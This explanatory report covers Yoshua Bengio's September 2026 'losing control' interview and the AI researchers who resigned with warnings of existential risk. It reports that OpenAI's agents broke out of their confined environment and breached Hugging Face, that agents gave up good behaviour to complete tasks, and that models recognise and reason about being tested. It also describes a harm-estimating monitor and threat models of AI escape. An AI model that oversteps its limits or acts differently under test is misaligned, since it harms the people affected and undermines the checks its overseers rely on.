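# The AI company resignations behind Yoshua Bengio's "losing control" interview, September 2026

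## The AFP interview and the background to it

On 16 September 2026 the news agency Agence France-Presse (AFP) published an interview with Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist whose research helped to found modern artificial intelligence. Bengio said that humanity is losing control of AI and that the world needs guardrails similar to nuclear arms controls. AFP interviewed him in Montreal on Tuesday 15 September, at a time when employees were leaving large AI companies and warning of a threat to human life. RTL Today published the full English text as *'We're losing control,' AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio tells AFP* (2026), and The Korea Times published it as *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026).

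AFP mentioned the resignations only in the second sentence of its article. It wrote that fears about AI had grown in recent weeks as workers from major companies "resigned with warnings about potentially existential threats to human life" if the pace of development went unchecked. AFP did not name the workers or their companies, or say how many had resigned. The plurals imply at least two people and two employers, and "recent weeks" suggests August and the first half of September.

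The sentence is also AFP's own, and nothing the agency quoted from Bengio mentions the people who left. He said there was a reason the companies were "saying this is going too fast, that we're losing control". Read strictly, the phrase in the headline is therefore his report of what companies say. The French wording in Le Nouvelliste's *IA : "on perd le contrôle"* (2026) is looser, and a reader can take the last clause as his own verdict. AFP took it that way in both languages. It was probably right to, because a week earlier, in the Time magazine essay *AI Is at a Turning Point*, Bengio (2026) had called recent cybersecurity incidents a preview of what losing control of AI looks like. The interview is good evidence of what Bengio thinks, but it provides very little evidence about who resigned or why.

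### What Bengio said

"People like me have been expecting this for a long time," he told AFP, adding that discussion of security had not been robust enough. His public statements from recent years support this. In February 2025 he presented the first International AI Safety Report, which researchers had compiled under his supervision, and AFP headlined its story *International report warns against loss of control over AI* (AFP, 2025). Two months later, in the recorded talk *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio (2025) described the dangers of AI systems that deceive people, act to preserve themselves and escape human control.

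In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, an open letter to AI researchers from October 2026, Bengio (2026) admitted that he had long played down colleagues' warnings because he could not face the thought that his life's work might do harm. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022, changed his mind. He has therefore been firmly convinced for a little under four years, though some of the people he had discounted began warning much earlier.

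Bengio considers AI that acts on its own the central threat. Just before quoting him on this, AFP mentioned the July breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents. An *AI agent* is an AI program that takes actions by itself, such as running code or using websites, whereas a plain chatbot only answers. Bengio warned of agents able to get past any company's cybersecurity. *Un des pionniers de l'IA dit qu'il est temps de «se réveiller»* (Van Dyk, 2026) reports a Canadian television interview later that week in which he explained the mechanism. Developers had set the agents a particular task, and to complete it the agents gave up other objectives, including behaving well and staying inside the environment that confined them. This can happen without malice if training has made finishing the task count for more than the restrictions around it.

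Bengio then described increasingly serious risks to AFP. Agents might bond with individual people and persuade them to act in ways that suit the agent and harm everyone else, which he thinks could have serious consequences for democracies. Later still, AI might be able to act in the physical world without human help. Each stage removes a limit on what a rogue program could do: first locked systems, then the need for willing human helpers, and finally the need for any human help. He placed the destruction of humanity at the far end of this range and called it "an extreme". An AI that shut down a banking system would already be very serious, he said.

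AFP reported that Bengio thinks the extreme case is possible, but gave no probability or date for it. He has been less guarded elsewhere, and The Next Web's *The most-cited computer scientist alive says AI could make humanity extinct* gave the timeframe of his warning as "within a decade". The difference matters because much of the dispute over the resignations is about how likely the worst outcome is and how soon it could come.

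Bengio called AI "an international challenge, a bit like nuclear weapons", and said nations must govern it through institutions, treaties and democratic safeguards. He said all firms would have to comply, especially the dominant American ones. AFP did not report what such a treaty would limit or how anyone would verify it. The nuclear comparison does not settle those questions, because inspectors can count warheads and weigh uranium, but anyone who holds a finished AI model can copy it like any other file. Proposals for AI treaties often start with the specialised chips and data centres needed for frontier training, which are easier to count. Bengio ended by saying the world could still move towards democratic values and shared power.

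### Bengio and LawZero

Bengio, who was 62 at the time of the interview, is a professor at the University of Montreal and the founder of Mila, the Quebec AI institute. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, often called computing's Nobel Prize, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun. All three work in deep learning, which trains large networks of simple computing units on data and is the basis of every leading AI model today. His warnings carry weight partly because he helped build the technology he is warning about and works outside the companies that sell it.

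In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit laboratory in Montreal, with about US$30 million from donors who included Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. The laboratory is building a system called Scientist AI. LawZero (2025) said the system should go beyond imitating people and focus on understanding and explaining data, so that it produces hypotheses people can trust. According to The Logic, a Canadian business publication, the system will have neither memory nor goals. The idea is that a program without goals has no reason to deceive anyone or resist being switched off.

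Such a system could help scientists directly, but its second use, checking what AI agents do, is more relevant to Bengio's worry about agents. As SiliconANGLE (2025) explained, an organisation would place Scientist AI between an agent and the world. When the agent proposes an action, Scientist AI estimates the probability that it would cause harm, and blocks it if the estimate is above a set threshold. With a threshold of 1 per cent, for example, an agent could not copy a customer database to an outside server if Scientist AI put the chance of harm at 5 per cent. The scheme depends on good estimates, including for actions by agents cleverer than any the designers had seen. Someone also has to choose a threshold low enough to stop harmful actions but high enough to leave the agent useful. The scheme protects only those who install it, which may be one reason why Bengio asks for treaties as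 well as better software.

On 16 September, the day after Bengio spoke to AFP, the governments of Canada and Germany announced CAN$300 million (US$216 million) for LawZero. AFP described the sum as awarded, but LawZero (2026) called it a commitment of "up to" that amount in its own release. The full sum would be about seven times what the laboratory started with. *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (Riehl, 2026), published by the technology site BetaKit, reports that the money will pay for a Berlin office, more researchers and dedicated computing infrastructure in Canada. LawZero has said that it chose to be a non-profit to insulate itself from market and government pressure. Insulation from government pressure becomes harder to maintain with two governments as major funders.

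As AFP told its readers, Bengio spoke to the agency on the eve of a funding announcement for an organisation that aims to reduce the danger he described. This doesn't make his warnings insincere, since he was giving them well before the money arrived.

### The terms of the dispute

The people who resigned, and those who answered them, use a small vocabulary that newspapers seldom explain.

A *frontier lab* is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains the most capable AI models. Training starts with *pretraining*, the largest stage, in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. A language model predicts the next fragment of a text, and the lab's computers compare the prediction with the actual text and slightly adjust the model's internal numbers to improve the next prediction. They repeat this an enormous number of times. The resulting model has a great deal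 of knowledge but little tendency to use it helpfully. Later stages teach it to follow instructions and carry out long tasks, largely by rewarding results that human or automated graders score well. People who work on pretraining therefore help determine how capable the next model will be, while the later stages do more to shape how it behaves.

*Capabilities research* makes models more able, and *safety research* makes them safer or easier to oversee. A method that lets a model write longer programs is capabilities research, while a tool that shows when a model is hiding its reasoning is safety research. Much work is both. Training models on human ratings began largely as safety research, but it also turned erratic text predictors into products that millions of people would pay for. Safety researchers deciding whether to stay at a frontier lab can therefore reasonably wonder whether their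 work reduces the danger or helps the company sell its next model.

*Alignment* is the problem of making an AI system's aims and behaviour match what people intend. It is hard because developers shape a model's aims indirectly, through training, rather than writing them in code. They then have to infer those aims from the model's behaviour, usually in tests. A model that behaves well in a test may behave differently when its actions have real consequences, or when its inputs suggest that nobody is checking.

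*Loss of control* means that people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their intentions. Poor alignment alone does not amount to this. If operators can still switch off a misbehaving agent and repair it, they are dealing with a fault, perhaps an expensive one. By this definition, the summer's incidents fall short of loss of control, and Bengio's word "preview" describes them better than AFP's headline does.

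The larger fears concern *superintelligence*, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. One route to it is *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better still. People disagree about how fast this loop would run. If one generation of models takes 12 months to develop and each generation halves the time needed for the next, development times run 12, 6, 3 months and so on, and the total never passes 24 months. If the remaining problems get harder as quickly as the AI gets better at research, every generation still takes 12 months. Chip shortages, or experiments that take time to run, would push development towards the slower case. In the faster case, the people checking each new model would have less and less time to do it.

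This is why AFP's sentence about the resignations focuses on pace. *Pacing* means deliberately slowing the development of the most capable models, by agreement or by law. By mid-September politicians had taken up the word, and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, spoke of industry efforts to "pace the frontier".

An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and irreversible loss of humanity's control over its own future. AFP's phrase about threats "to human life" suggests only death, but researchers would also count it as an existential catastrophe if everyone survived and AI systems permanently ran the world against human wishes. A *public resignation* is a departure that the employee announces together with reasons critical of the company or the industry. People often leave frontier labs for other jobs, for money or from exhaustion, and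 most of them don't publicly warn about existential risk.

### July to 16 September 2026

- **July:** OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face, a breach that OpenAI later discloses.
- **27 July:** LawZero (2026) announces a donation of computing resources from the chip maker Nvidia for Scientist AI.
- **The weeks before 16 September:** Workers at major AI companies resign with warnings of existential danger; AFP gives no exact dates.
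- **9 September:** Time publishes Bengio's essay on losing control of AI.
- **14 September:** US President Donald Trump dismisses warnings about AI risks as "hoaxes".
- **15 September:** AFP interviews Bengio in Montreal.
- **16 September:** Von der Leyen, speaking in Strasbourg, says she will invite the largest AI labs to talks on pacing.
- **16 September:** Canada and Germany announce up to CAN$300 million for LawZero at a conference in Montreal.
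- **16 September:** AFP publishes the interview in French and English.

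## Who resigned, and when

AFP gave no names, so the only way to identify whom it meant is to compare its description with the people who left. To match, a person must have worked at a major AI company, gone public between 1 August and 15 September 2026, and warned of an existential danger. The date range is a generous reading of "recent weeks" in an article of 16 September. Complaints about advertising or poor management do not count.

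Four people meet these conditions, though one does so only if "existential" is read loosely. Two resigned from Anthropic and two from Google DeepMind. The two from DeepMind worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), an imprecise term for AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Two of the four were moving to METR, an independent non-profit that evaluates how safe AI companies' systems are.

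| Name | Company | Job | Left | Announced | Next job |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jacob Coxon | Anthropic, previously OpenAI | Pretraining researcher | 8 September | 8 September | None announced; leaving the industry |
| Joe Benton | Anthropic | Head of a safety research team | About 28 August | 2 September (departure), 11 September (warning) | METR |
| Josh Engels | Google DeepMind | AGI safety researcher | About 22 August | 11 September (press), 12 September (own post) | METR |
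| Bilal Chughtai | Google DeepMind | Research engineer, AGI safety and alignment | July, according to LinkedIn | 14 September | Helping more people work on catastrophic AI risk; employer not given |

AFP almost certainly had Coxon in mind, because it had reported his resignation a week earlier. It may also have meant the other three, but this is an inference. News outlets had covered all four by 15 September, so AFP's journalists could have known about them when they wrote the sentence.

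### Jacob Coxon

Coxon is British, studied mathematics and was 27 when he resigned. *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026), an AFP report published in The Straits Times, describes his three years of pretraining work, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, which he considered more cautious. He joined OpenAI in 2023, moved to Anthropic in May 2026 and resigned four months later, according to *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (2026), in which the Chinese newsletter 不懂经 retells interviews from New York magazine.

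Most others who have left a frontier lab with a warning worked on safety or policy. Coxon did capabilities research, so he was helping to build what he said he feared. *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios, reported that Coxon gave up his Anthropic equity to leave, while the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. This makes it harder to argue that he spoke out for money, although it has no bearing on whether he is right.

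He had no job to go to. According to the Chinese newsletter's account of the New York interview, he said that he did not want to take part, that he would quit and more or less tell everyone, and that he had no idea what would come after that.

Reports differ on the day he announced his resignation. Some say Monday. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #81*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, give 9 September, a Wednesday. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) and a Wall Street Journal story carried by the Greek newspaper To Vima both say he resigned on Tuesday.

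Coxon announced his resignation on X on Tuesday 8 September, at 5.04 pm in California. That was four minutes past midnight on 9 September in Coordinated Universal Time, and it was no longer Monday anywhere in the world. The time comes from the post's identification number, which gives the milliseconds since a fixed moment in November 2010 when divided by 2^22. The newsletter's date is right for a reader in London.

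Of the three Anthropic researchers who Axios said went public that night, only Coxon had resigned. Axios's count may have added to the impression of a mass departure. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, backed Coxon in a reply but wrote as a current employee.

### Benton, Engels and Chughtai

Joe Benton led a safety research team at Anthropic and reported to Hubinger. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, an essay of 11 September, Benton (2026) wrote that he had left two weeks earlier, which would be about 28 August. The essay links to an X post about his leaving, which the post's ID number dates to 2 September. He wrote that he had meant to explain himself at greater length "at some point", but Coxon's resignation made him want to say more right away. He meets the condition about existential danger because he warned that humanity might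 not survive the arrival of AI agents smarter than any living person.

His next employer, METR, had just investigated the Hugging Face break-in by OpenAI's agents. He and Josh Engels were joining METR to study incidents in which AI systems stray from human instructions, according to International Business Times' *More Researchers Are Quitting Anthropic And Google* (2026).

That article appeared on 11 September, so Engels's departure was public by then. He posted his own account on X the next day. *'AI Has The Potential To Kill Us All'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that he said in the post that he had left DeepMind three weeks earlier, on about 22 August. The decision surprised some of his friends and family. He had enjoyed the job and had turned down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI. At METR he planned to study how misalignment arises during training, test whether existing safeguards are adequate,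 and ask whether the industry is on course to solve the problem.

It is less clear whether Engels warned of an existential danger. Hindustan Times' *Google DeepMind researcher quits with grim warning on AI causing ‘immense harm’* (2026) quotes his phrase "immense harm" and gives his timeframe as the next five years. Immense harm can fall well short of extinction, such as a cyberattack that cuts off a country's electricity for a month. But Kanchwala also reports that Engels thought recursive self-improvement by a misaligned system could be catastrophic, and that he called the danger the most pressing problem in the world. A strict count would leave him out and give three people, but he belongs with the others under AFP's looser wording, "potentially existential" threats.

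Bilal Chughtai wrote on X on Monday 14 September that he had "recently resigned" from Google DeepMind and believed AI could kill everyone. Reuters' *Ex-Google DeepMind researcher adds to warnings that AI could ‘kill all humans’* (2026) cites his LinkedIn profile, which showed that he had left in July, at least six weeks before his post and perhaps more than ten. The date is approximate because people fill in their own LinkedIn profiles, usually to the nearest month. He still belongs in the group because AFP described resignations accompanied by warnings, and his warning came the day before Bengio's interview, but a count of only those who left their jobs in August and September would exclude him.

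### August, and the word "wave"

Nobody is known to have publicly resigned over existential danger in August itself. Benton left Anthropic and Engels left Google DeepMind in the second half of the month, but their warnings appeared in September. The September reports on the four name nobody who resigned from OpenAI, Meta or Elon Musk's xAI in August with such a warning. OpenAI's absence is a little surprising, since its agents had carried out the summer's worst incident and it had lost more people this way than any other lab.

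The four people made their announcements within seven days, from 8 to 14 September, but they had left their jobs over a period of at least five weeks, and possibly more than two months. "Wave" therefore describes the announcements better than the departures. Chughtai left first, then Engels, then Benton, and Coxon last, which is nearly the reverse of what a newspaper reader would have assumed. International Business Times reported that Benton and Engels left days after Coxon.

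Benton, Engels and Chughtai had already left their jobs when Coxon posted, so he did not set off their resignations. His post seems to have given them a reason to speak, or an audience if they did. Benton said this was true of him, but for Engels and Chughtai the only evidence is the timing. The three are also harder to dismiss as imitators, because they resigned before anyone could have known how much attention Coxon would attract.

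Four is also a small number in an industry where people change jobs often. In June, Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) reported that Google DeepMind had lost two far better-known researchers within days. Noam Shazeer, a co-author of the 2017 paper that introduced the design behind today's language models, went to OpenAI. John Jumper, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, went to Anthropic. Neither man left in protest, and both moved to other frontier labs.

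### Public resignations before September 2026

OpenAI's departures in 2024 were closer to an exodus than those in the summer of 2026, when four people left two companies. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, quit in April 2024. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and Jan Leike resigned in May. They had jointly led the "superalignment" team, which looked for ways to control AI far more capable than people. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that by August only about 16 remained of roughly 30 people who had worked on AGI safety, and that nobody had coordinated the departures.

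Few of the 14 or so who left spoke out as Leike had, and money may be part of the reason. When Kokotajlo resigned, OpenAI would let him keep the shares he had already earned only if he signed a promise not to criticise the company. He refused and, according to 不懂经, kept the shares in the end, but others in his position could not have counted on that. A count of public resignations therefore probably misses some people who left with the same fears, at least in that period.

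Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI, also left in 2024. He later founded AVERI, an organisation that aims to audit AI companies, arguing that they should not audit themselves. Benton and Engels similarly moved from working on safety inside a lab to checking labs from outside, at METR.

The next group of resignations came in February 2026, for much more mixed reasons. On 9 February, Mrinank Sharma of Anthropic posted a letter to colleagues warning that "the world is in peril". CNN (2026) found the letter cryptic. It referred only vaguely to Anthropic and gave no clear reason for his departure, though Sharma wrote about how hard it was to let values govern actions. CNN called him head of the company's Safeguards Research team, and Anthropic replied that he was neither the head of safety nor in charge of its broader safeguards. Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026)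 noted that he was leaving partly to write poetry.

In the same week, OpenAI researcher Zoë Hitzig resigned through an essay in The New York Times. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) explains that she objected to the company's advertising plans and to the possibility that ChatGPT would manipulate its users. These complaints are serious, but they concern a business model and have little to do with extinction. Two xAI co-founders also quit that week, within 24 hours of each other. Tech Brew (2026) discussed the week's departures in the context of public concern that safety was getting less priority than new features and marketing, a broader worry than the one AFP described in September.

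If AFP had written its sentence in February, the description would have fitted Sharma loosely and Hitzig hardly at all. The September group was much more consistent, since all four were technical researchers who linked their warnings to the race towards superintelligence.

The companies involved had also changed. Fortune (2026) observed after Coxon's post that such dramatic resignations "are not uncommon" in the industry, but that most public criticism had targeted OpenAI. Anthropic, which presents itself as the lab most concerned with safety, had largely escaped it. In September, two of the four resignations were from Anthropic. Coxon blamed both his former employers, while Benton wrote that the problem was not specific to one company.

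### David Robinson's essay

The next prominent resignation was from OpenAI and came after Bengio's interview. On Saturday 3 October The Atlantic published "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken" by David Robinson, who had led transparency work on the company's safety team. In three and a half years there, he helped to draft its preparedness framework, which sets out how OpenAI judges whether a model is too dangerous to release without stronger safeguards. He also oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches of frontier models, according to *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'* (2026), a Reuters report in Tuoi Tre News.

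Robinson criticized what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, in which the company releases a system, watches for problems and strengthens its safeguards in response. Most software improves this way, and the method works as long as each failure is small enough to recover from. Robinson argued that failures are inevitable and that their stakes grow as the technology becomes more capable. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) reports that he cited OpenAI's failure to prevent its AI from going rogue during testing.

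Robinson wanted safeguards more like those of nuclear power and aviation. Nuclear operators have to show that a plant is safe before they start it, and they build in enough layers of protection that one employee's mistake cannot cause a disaster. He thought frontier labs should likewise have more safety expertise and do more research before they develop more capable systems. He said he and his colleagues had been too busy moving from one launch to the next to think about fundamental changes.

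Robinson's nuclear comparison was about power stations and how a company runs day to day, which OpenAI could change without waiting for any government. The comparison Bengio made to AFP was about weapons and treaties between states.

OpenAI replied that it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage, and that it paused training or held models back when it needed to slow down. It had some evidence for this. AFP reported that the company had stopped training its latest models for two weeks in August. In late September, OpenAI cancelled the release of a new model over safety concerns. But the August pause came after the Hugging Face break-in, so it does little to answer the criticism that OpenAI tightens its safeguards only after something goes wrong.

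Robinson went public more than two weeks after AFP's article, so AFP cannot have meant him. Bloomberg accurately described him as joining "a growing chorus" of employees raising alarms, but readers who find the stories in a search today may mistake him for one of the September group.

### The October dismissals

On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, so their departures do not count as resignations.

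OpenAI and the three safety researchers it fired give conflicting accounts of the dismissals, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and responded that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement over safety inside the company.

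Both accounts could be partly true. An outside evaluator is useful only if it learns things a company would rather keep private, and a policy on sensitive information is likely to cover those things. Judging who was right would require knowing what the researchers shared and what OpenAI had authorised them to share.

The case affects how people interpret later resignations, but it is not evidence about those who had left by mid-September. Employees who saw colleagues lose their jobs after dealing with an outside evaluator may be slower to raise concerns internally, or quicker to leave before raising them.

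### How lists of ten names come about

News stories often placed Coxon in a long line of predecessors. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) grouped him with Geoffrey Hinton, Leike and Sutskever as insiders who had raised the same alarm. Hinton, who left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI, fits that description well apart from the date, and Leike fits it fairly well. Sutskever fits it poorly, because his farewell message in May 2024 expressed confidence that OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AGI.

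Three days after AFP's article, HuffPost Greece ran a headline about Coxon and nine other scientists who had resigned and were warning about AI. The article, *Ο 27χρονος Τζέικομπ Κόξον που εγκατέλειψε την Anthropic πετώντας «βόμβες»* (Quick, 2026), qualifies the headline by explaining that the ten are not a single group with a common demand. Some fear future systems, some object to how companies use today's tools, and others are concerned with researchers' freedom to speak in public. If only four people fit AFP's description, at least six of the ten left at another time or for another reason.

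The eight people in New York magazine's interviews of 5 October had left OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind in different years and for different reasons. Coxon feared the next models he would have helped to train. Others objected to working with the military. Pamela Mishkin, who had run economic research at OpenAI, was mainly worried about jobs. She thought the safety debate had neglected the economic shock that might come long before any question of extinction. Jeff Wu spent six years at OpenAI, moved to Anthropic in 2024 and later left Anthropic too.

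These people all lost confidence in the companies they worked for, which gives a magazine good reason to interview them together. But their number is weak evidence of how many experts expect AI to kill everyone, and even weaker evidence of how many resigned for that reason in the weeks before Bengio spoke to AFP.

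## The argument of those who resigned

Jacob Coxon explained his resignation in seven posts on X. The journalist Revkin (2026) reproduced them in full the same evening in *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic*. Coxon published no documents and did not explain how an advanced AI would kill anyone. He predicted what AI will soon be able to do, described what the people building it believe, gave his view on who may take such a risk, and proposed a way to slow down. He could vouch for some of these claims from his own experience, but the others are forecasts and value judgements.

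### What AI will soon be able to do

Coxon began by predicting that AI systems would soon be superhuman, able to hack anything, transform any field overnight and "acquire real power and resources". He wrote that everyone had already seen progress in each of these areas, and that it was not slowing.

The evidence for the three abilities is uneven. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, which showed that AI could hack a real company but not that it could hack "anything". On research, Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code merged into the company's codebase. Engineers there were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. But writing code is only part of research, and someone still has to decide what to try. Coxon gave no example of AI acquiring power or resources, the ability that matters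 most to a threat against human life.

Coxon was more precise in his interview with New York magazine, which 不懂经 retold in Chinese. He said researchers still had to give AI ideas, point it in the right direction and put a lot of effort into supervising it. He feared that a later generation would have ideas as good as theirs, so that a person could tell it to do good research and leave it running. A lab could test this by giving a new model only that instruction and comparing the results with its own researchers' work. If successive generations still needed people to choose the questions, Coxon's forecast would look wrong, or at least early.

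When Coxon started the job, it felt much like any other mathematical research. By the end he had seen what the next round of models was expected to do, and he thought he might be afraid of them, or if not, then certainly of the generation after. As Open Magazine's *‘AI could kill us all’* (2026) pointed out, he was not arguing that today's chatbots are about to wipe out humanity, so the good behaviour of current models does little to refute him.

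Coxon told the Wall Street Journal that some of the most aggressive timelines already looked plausible and that events could slip beyond effective human control by the end of 2027, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Resigns, Warning Labs Are Racing Toward Uncontrollable AI*. If people can still correct and stop their AI systems in 2028, those timelines will have proved wrong. That would not quite prove Coxon wrong, since he said only that humans could lose control by then.

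### What the people building AI believe

Coxon's best-known claim is that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He is reporting his colleagues' beliefs, and his report could be accurate even if their fear is mistaken. The best way to check it would be to survey technical staff at the frontier labs anonymously, asking them how likely they think this outcome is and when they think it could happen.

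Evan Hubinger, who still works at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon and put the risk above 10 per cent within the next decade, Fortune reported. But Hubinger was looking ahead to 2036 and Coxon only to about 2030, so someone could share Hubinger's view and still think extinction by 2030 very unlikely. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that leading researchers put the odds of an AI "catastrophe", which need not kill everyone, at 10 per cent, 20 per cent and sometimes far more.

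The word "could" also covers a wide range of probabilities, since a researcher who believes that AI could kill everyone might put the chance at 1 per cent or at 50 per cent. Coxon's argument may hold even at the lower figure, because a 1 per cent chance of killing all of the about eight billion people alive equals 80 million expected deaths.

Coxon also wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words to "sound sensible" in the press, but that he hears the same people express fear in private. This is weaker testimony because he named nobody, and Open Magazine noted that outsiders cannot verify it. If a lawsuit made internal messages public, they could support or contradict his account.

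Coxon insisted that none of this was a "marketing stunt", in which companies talk about extinction to make their products seem powerful. He gave up Anthropic equity that was two months from vesting, which supports his claim. He told Mills that he still has equity in OpenAI, but it would probably lose value if governments stopped companies from improving their models. He was therefore unlikely to be promoting either company, but his finances don't show what motivated the executives he described.

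### Why they keep building it

Coxon asked why people at the labs are still building it if they believe this. His answer differed for each of his former employers. Many people at OpenAI, he wrote, "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He said Anthropic's staff understand the stakes well but believe that nobody else will act responsibly, and that they therefore have to build it first.

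This is also testimony, but it depends partly on Coxon's judgment of what other people think. Two days before his post, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that racing ahead at all costs "seems absurd once one internalizes the seriousness of the stakes", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). One scientist's statement cannot refute a claim about "many" employees, but it shows that the concern had reached the top of the company. Coxon left OpenAI in May, two months before its agents broke into Hugging Face, so he could not have seen from the inside how the break-in changed opinion at OpenAI.

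His account of Anthropic has better support. Jeff Wu, who also worked for both companies, told New York magazine about a similar contrast between them. In 不懂经's retelling, he said OpenAI emphasised the benefits of AI and so played down the most extreme risks, while Anthropic emphasised the danger and needed its competitors to be the villains. Coxon likewise told Mills that there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped to justify pushing ahead. Both men are critics who left, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from people with no grievance.

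A conversation with Anthropic's head of research about the company's plans for the coming year convinced Coxon to resign. As he remembered it, some of the people involved no longer expected government regulation to arrive in time and had even less hope of international cooperation. He had assumed that all of society would be taking superintelligence seriously by the time it was close. His account of the conversation is among the most specific things he has said about Anthropic, and the other participants could confirm or deny it.

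Coxon was kinder to Anthropic in interviews than in his posts, where he wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly". He told Wired that Anthropic was by far the most responsible company in the field (Gonzales, 2026, *Anthropic Researcher Quits*), and he told Mills that he had not seen it compromise safety to keep up with competitors. These statements are compatible if he thinks it is irresponsible to take part in the race at all. His account contains no evidence of present misconduct at Anthropic. He expected the harm to come later, because a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners" or skip steps in its oversight.

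Coxon did describe one present problem with oversight, telling Mills that models now recognize when they are being tested and reason about it, and that this is "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". That weakens the tests labs rely on to decide whether a model is safe to release. Other researchers can check his claim by reading the reasoning that models write out during tests.

### Who may take the gamble

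Coxon called entering the race a "hubristic gamble that should not be launched from a private company's Slack" (its office messaging app). This is a value judgement, since someone could accept all his factual claims and still think that a careful company should take the risk if a careless one otherwise would. Coxon answered that anyone who rushes alignment should need "extraordinary confidence that there are no better trajectories available".

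This disagreement depends on a careful lab's chance of winning the race and the chance of an agreement if it stays out, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20 per cent if a careless lab builds superintelligence first, 10 per cent if a careful lab does, and 2 per cent if all the labs agree to slow down. Suppose also that racing rules out an agreement. If the careful lab is sure to win if it races, it should stay out only if it thinks the chance of an agreement is above about 56 per cent. If it would win only half the time, racing carries a 15 per cent risk, and the threshold falls to about 28 per cent.

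Much of the dispute between Coxon and his former colleagues is therefore about whether companies and governments can reach an agreement. Unlike Coxon, the people he described at Anthropic had largely given up on one. Whatever the chances of an agreement, he also objected that nearly everyone who would bear the risk works outside these companies and has had no say in the decision.

### Agreements between labs and a temporary ban

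Coxon wrote that he was optimistic about coordination because "warning shots" such as the Hugging Face attack had made pacing agreements between American labs more viable.

Public statements support a modest version of it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in July that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", and CNN (2026) linked the remark to recent incidents while testing advanced models. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reported in his newsletter that about 1,337 people, including senior staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, had asked the US government to help them pace AI progress. But the incidents cannot explain everyone's position, because Fortune reported in June, before the Hugging Face attack, that Anthropic was urging an industry-wide pause.

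Expressing willingness to slow down is also much easier than reaching an agreement to do so, which would need a limit, a way to check compliance and a penalty for violations. Axios observed that executives and researchers doubted they could safely slow the race on their own and were urging governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose restraint. Everyone can therefore want a limit and still wait for someone else to set it. A signed agreement with outside verification would show that Coxon was right, but if several more serious incidents passed without one, he was probably too optimistic.

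He was less hopeful about the rest of the world. Preventing a global race, he wrote, "may require costly actions such as a temporary ban on improving model capabilities". He did not say how long the ban should last, who would enforce it or what would have to happen before it ended. A ban on large training runs would still let companies get more out of existing models with better software, while a ban on every kind of improvement would be very hard to police.

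An AI reporter at Fortune (2026) complained that posts like this leave the public anxious and "unsure what to do next". In his final appeal, Coxon asked researchers at the labs whether they wanted to start a superintelligent "RL run" (reinforcement learning, or training by reward) without a rigorous understanding of the system's mind. He urged them to call for different conditions. He did not ask them to resign, though Bengio would do so in his open letter a month later.

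### Chughtai's argument

Bilal Chughtai explained more fully than Coxon why he expects things to go wrong. As Kanchwala reports, Chughtai argued that researchers still know very little about how to train AI systems to reliably want what people want, and that capabilities are growing faster than this knowledge. He had entered the field in early 2022, when AI systems were far less capable. He thought the Hugging Face break-in illustrated what could go wrong if a future superintelligence were misaligned.

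His argument depends on which comes first, superintelligence or the knowledge needed to make it safe. If superintelligence is three years away and alignment needs five more years of work, halving the pace of capabilities research leaves a year to spare, but it is not enough if alignment needs ten. Slowing down helps only if the slowdown is large enough and alignment research continues at full speed.

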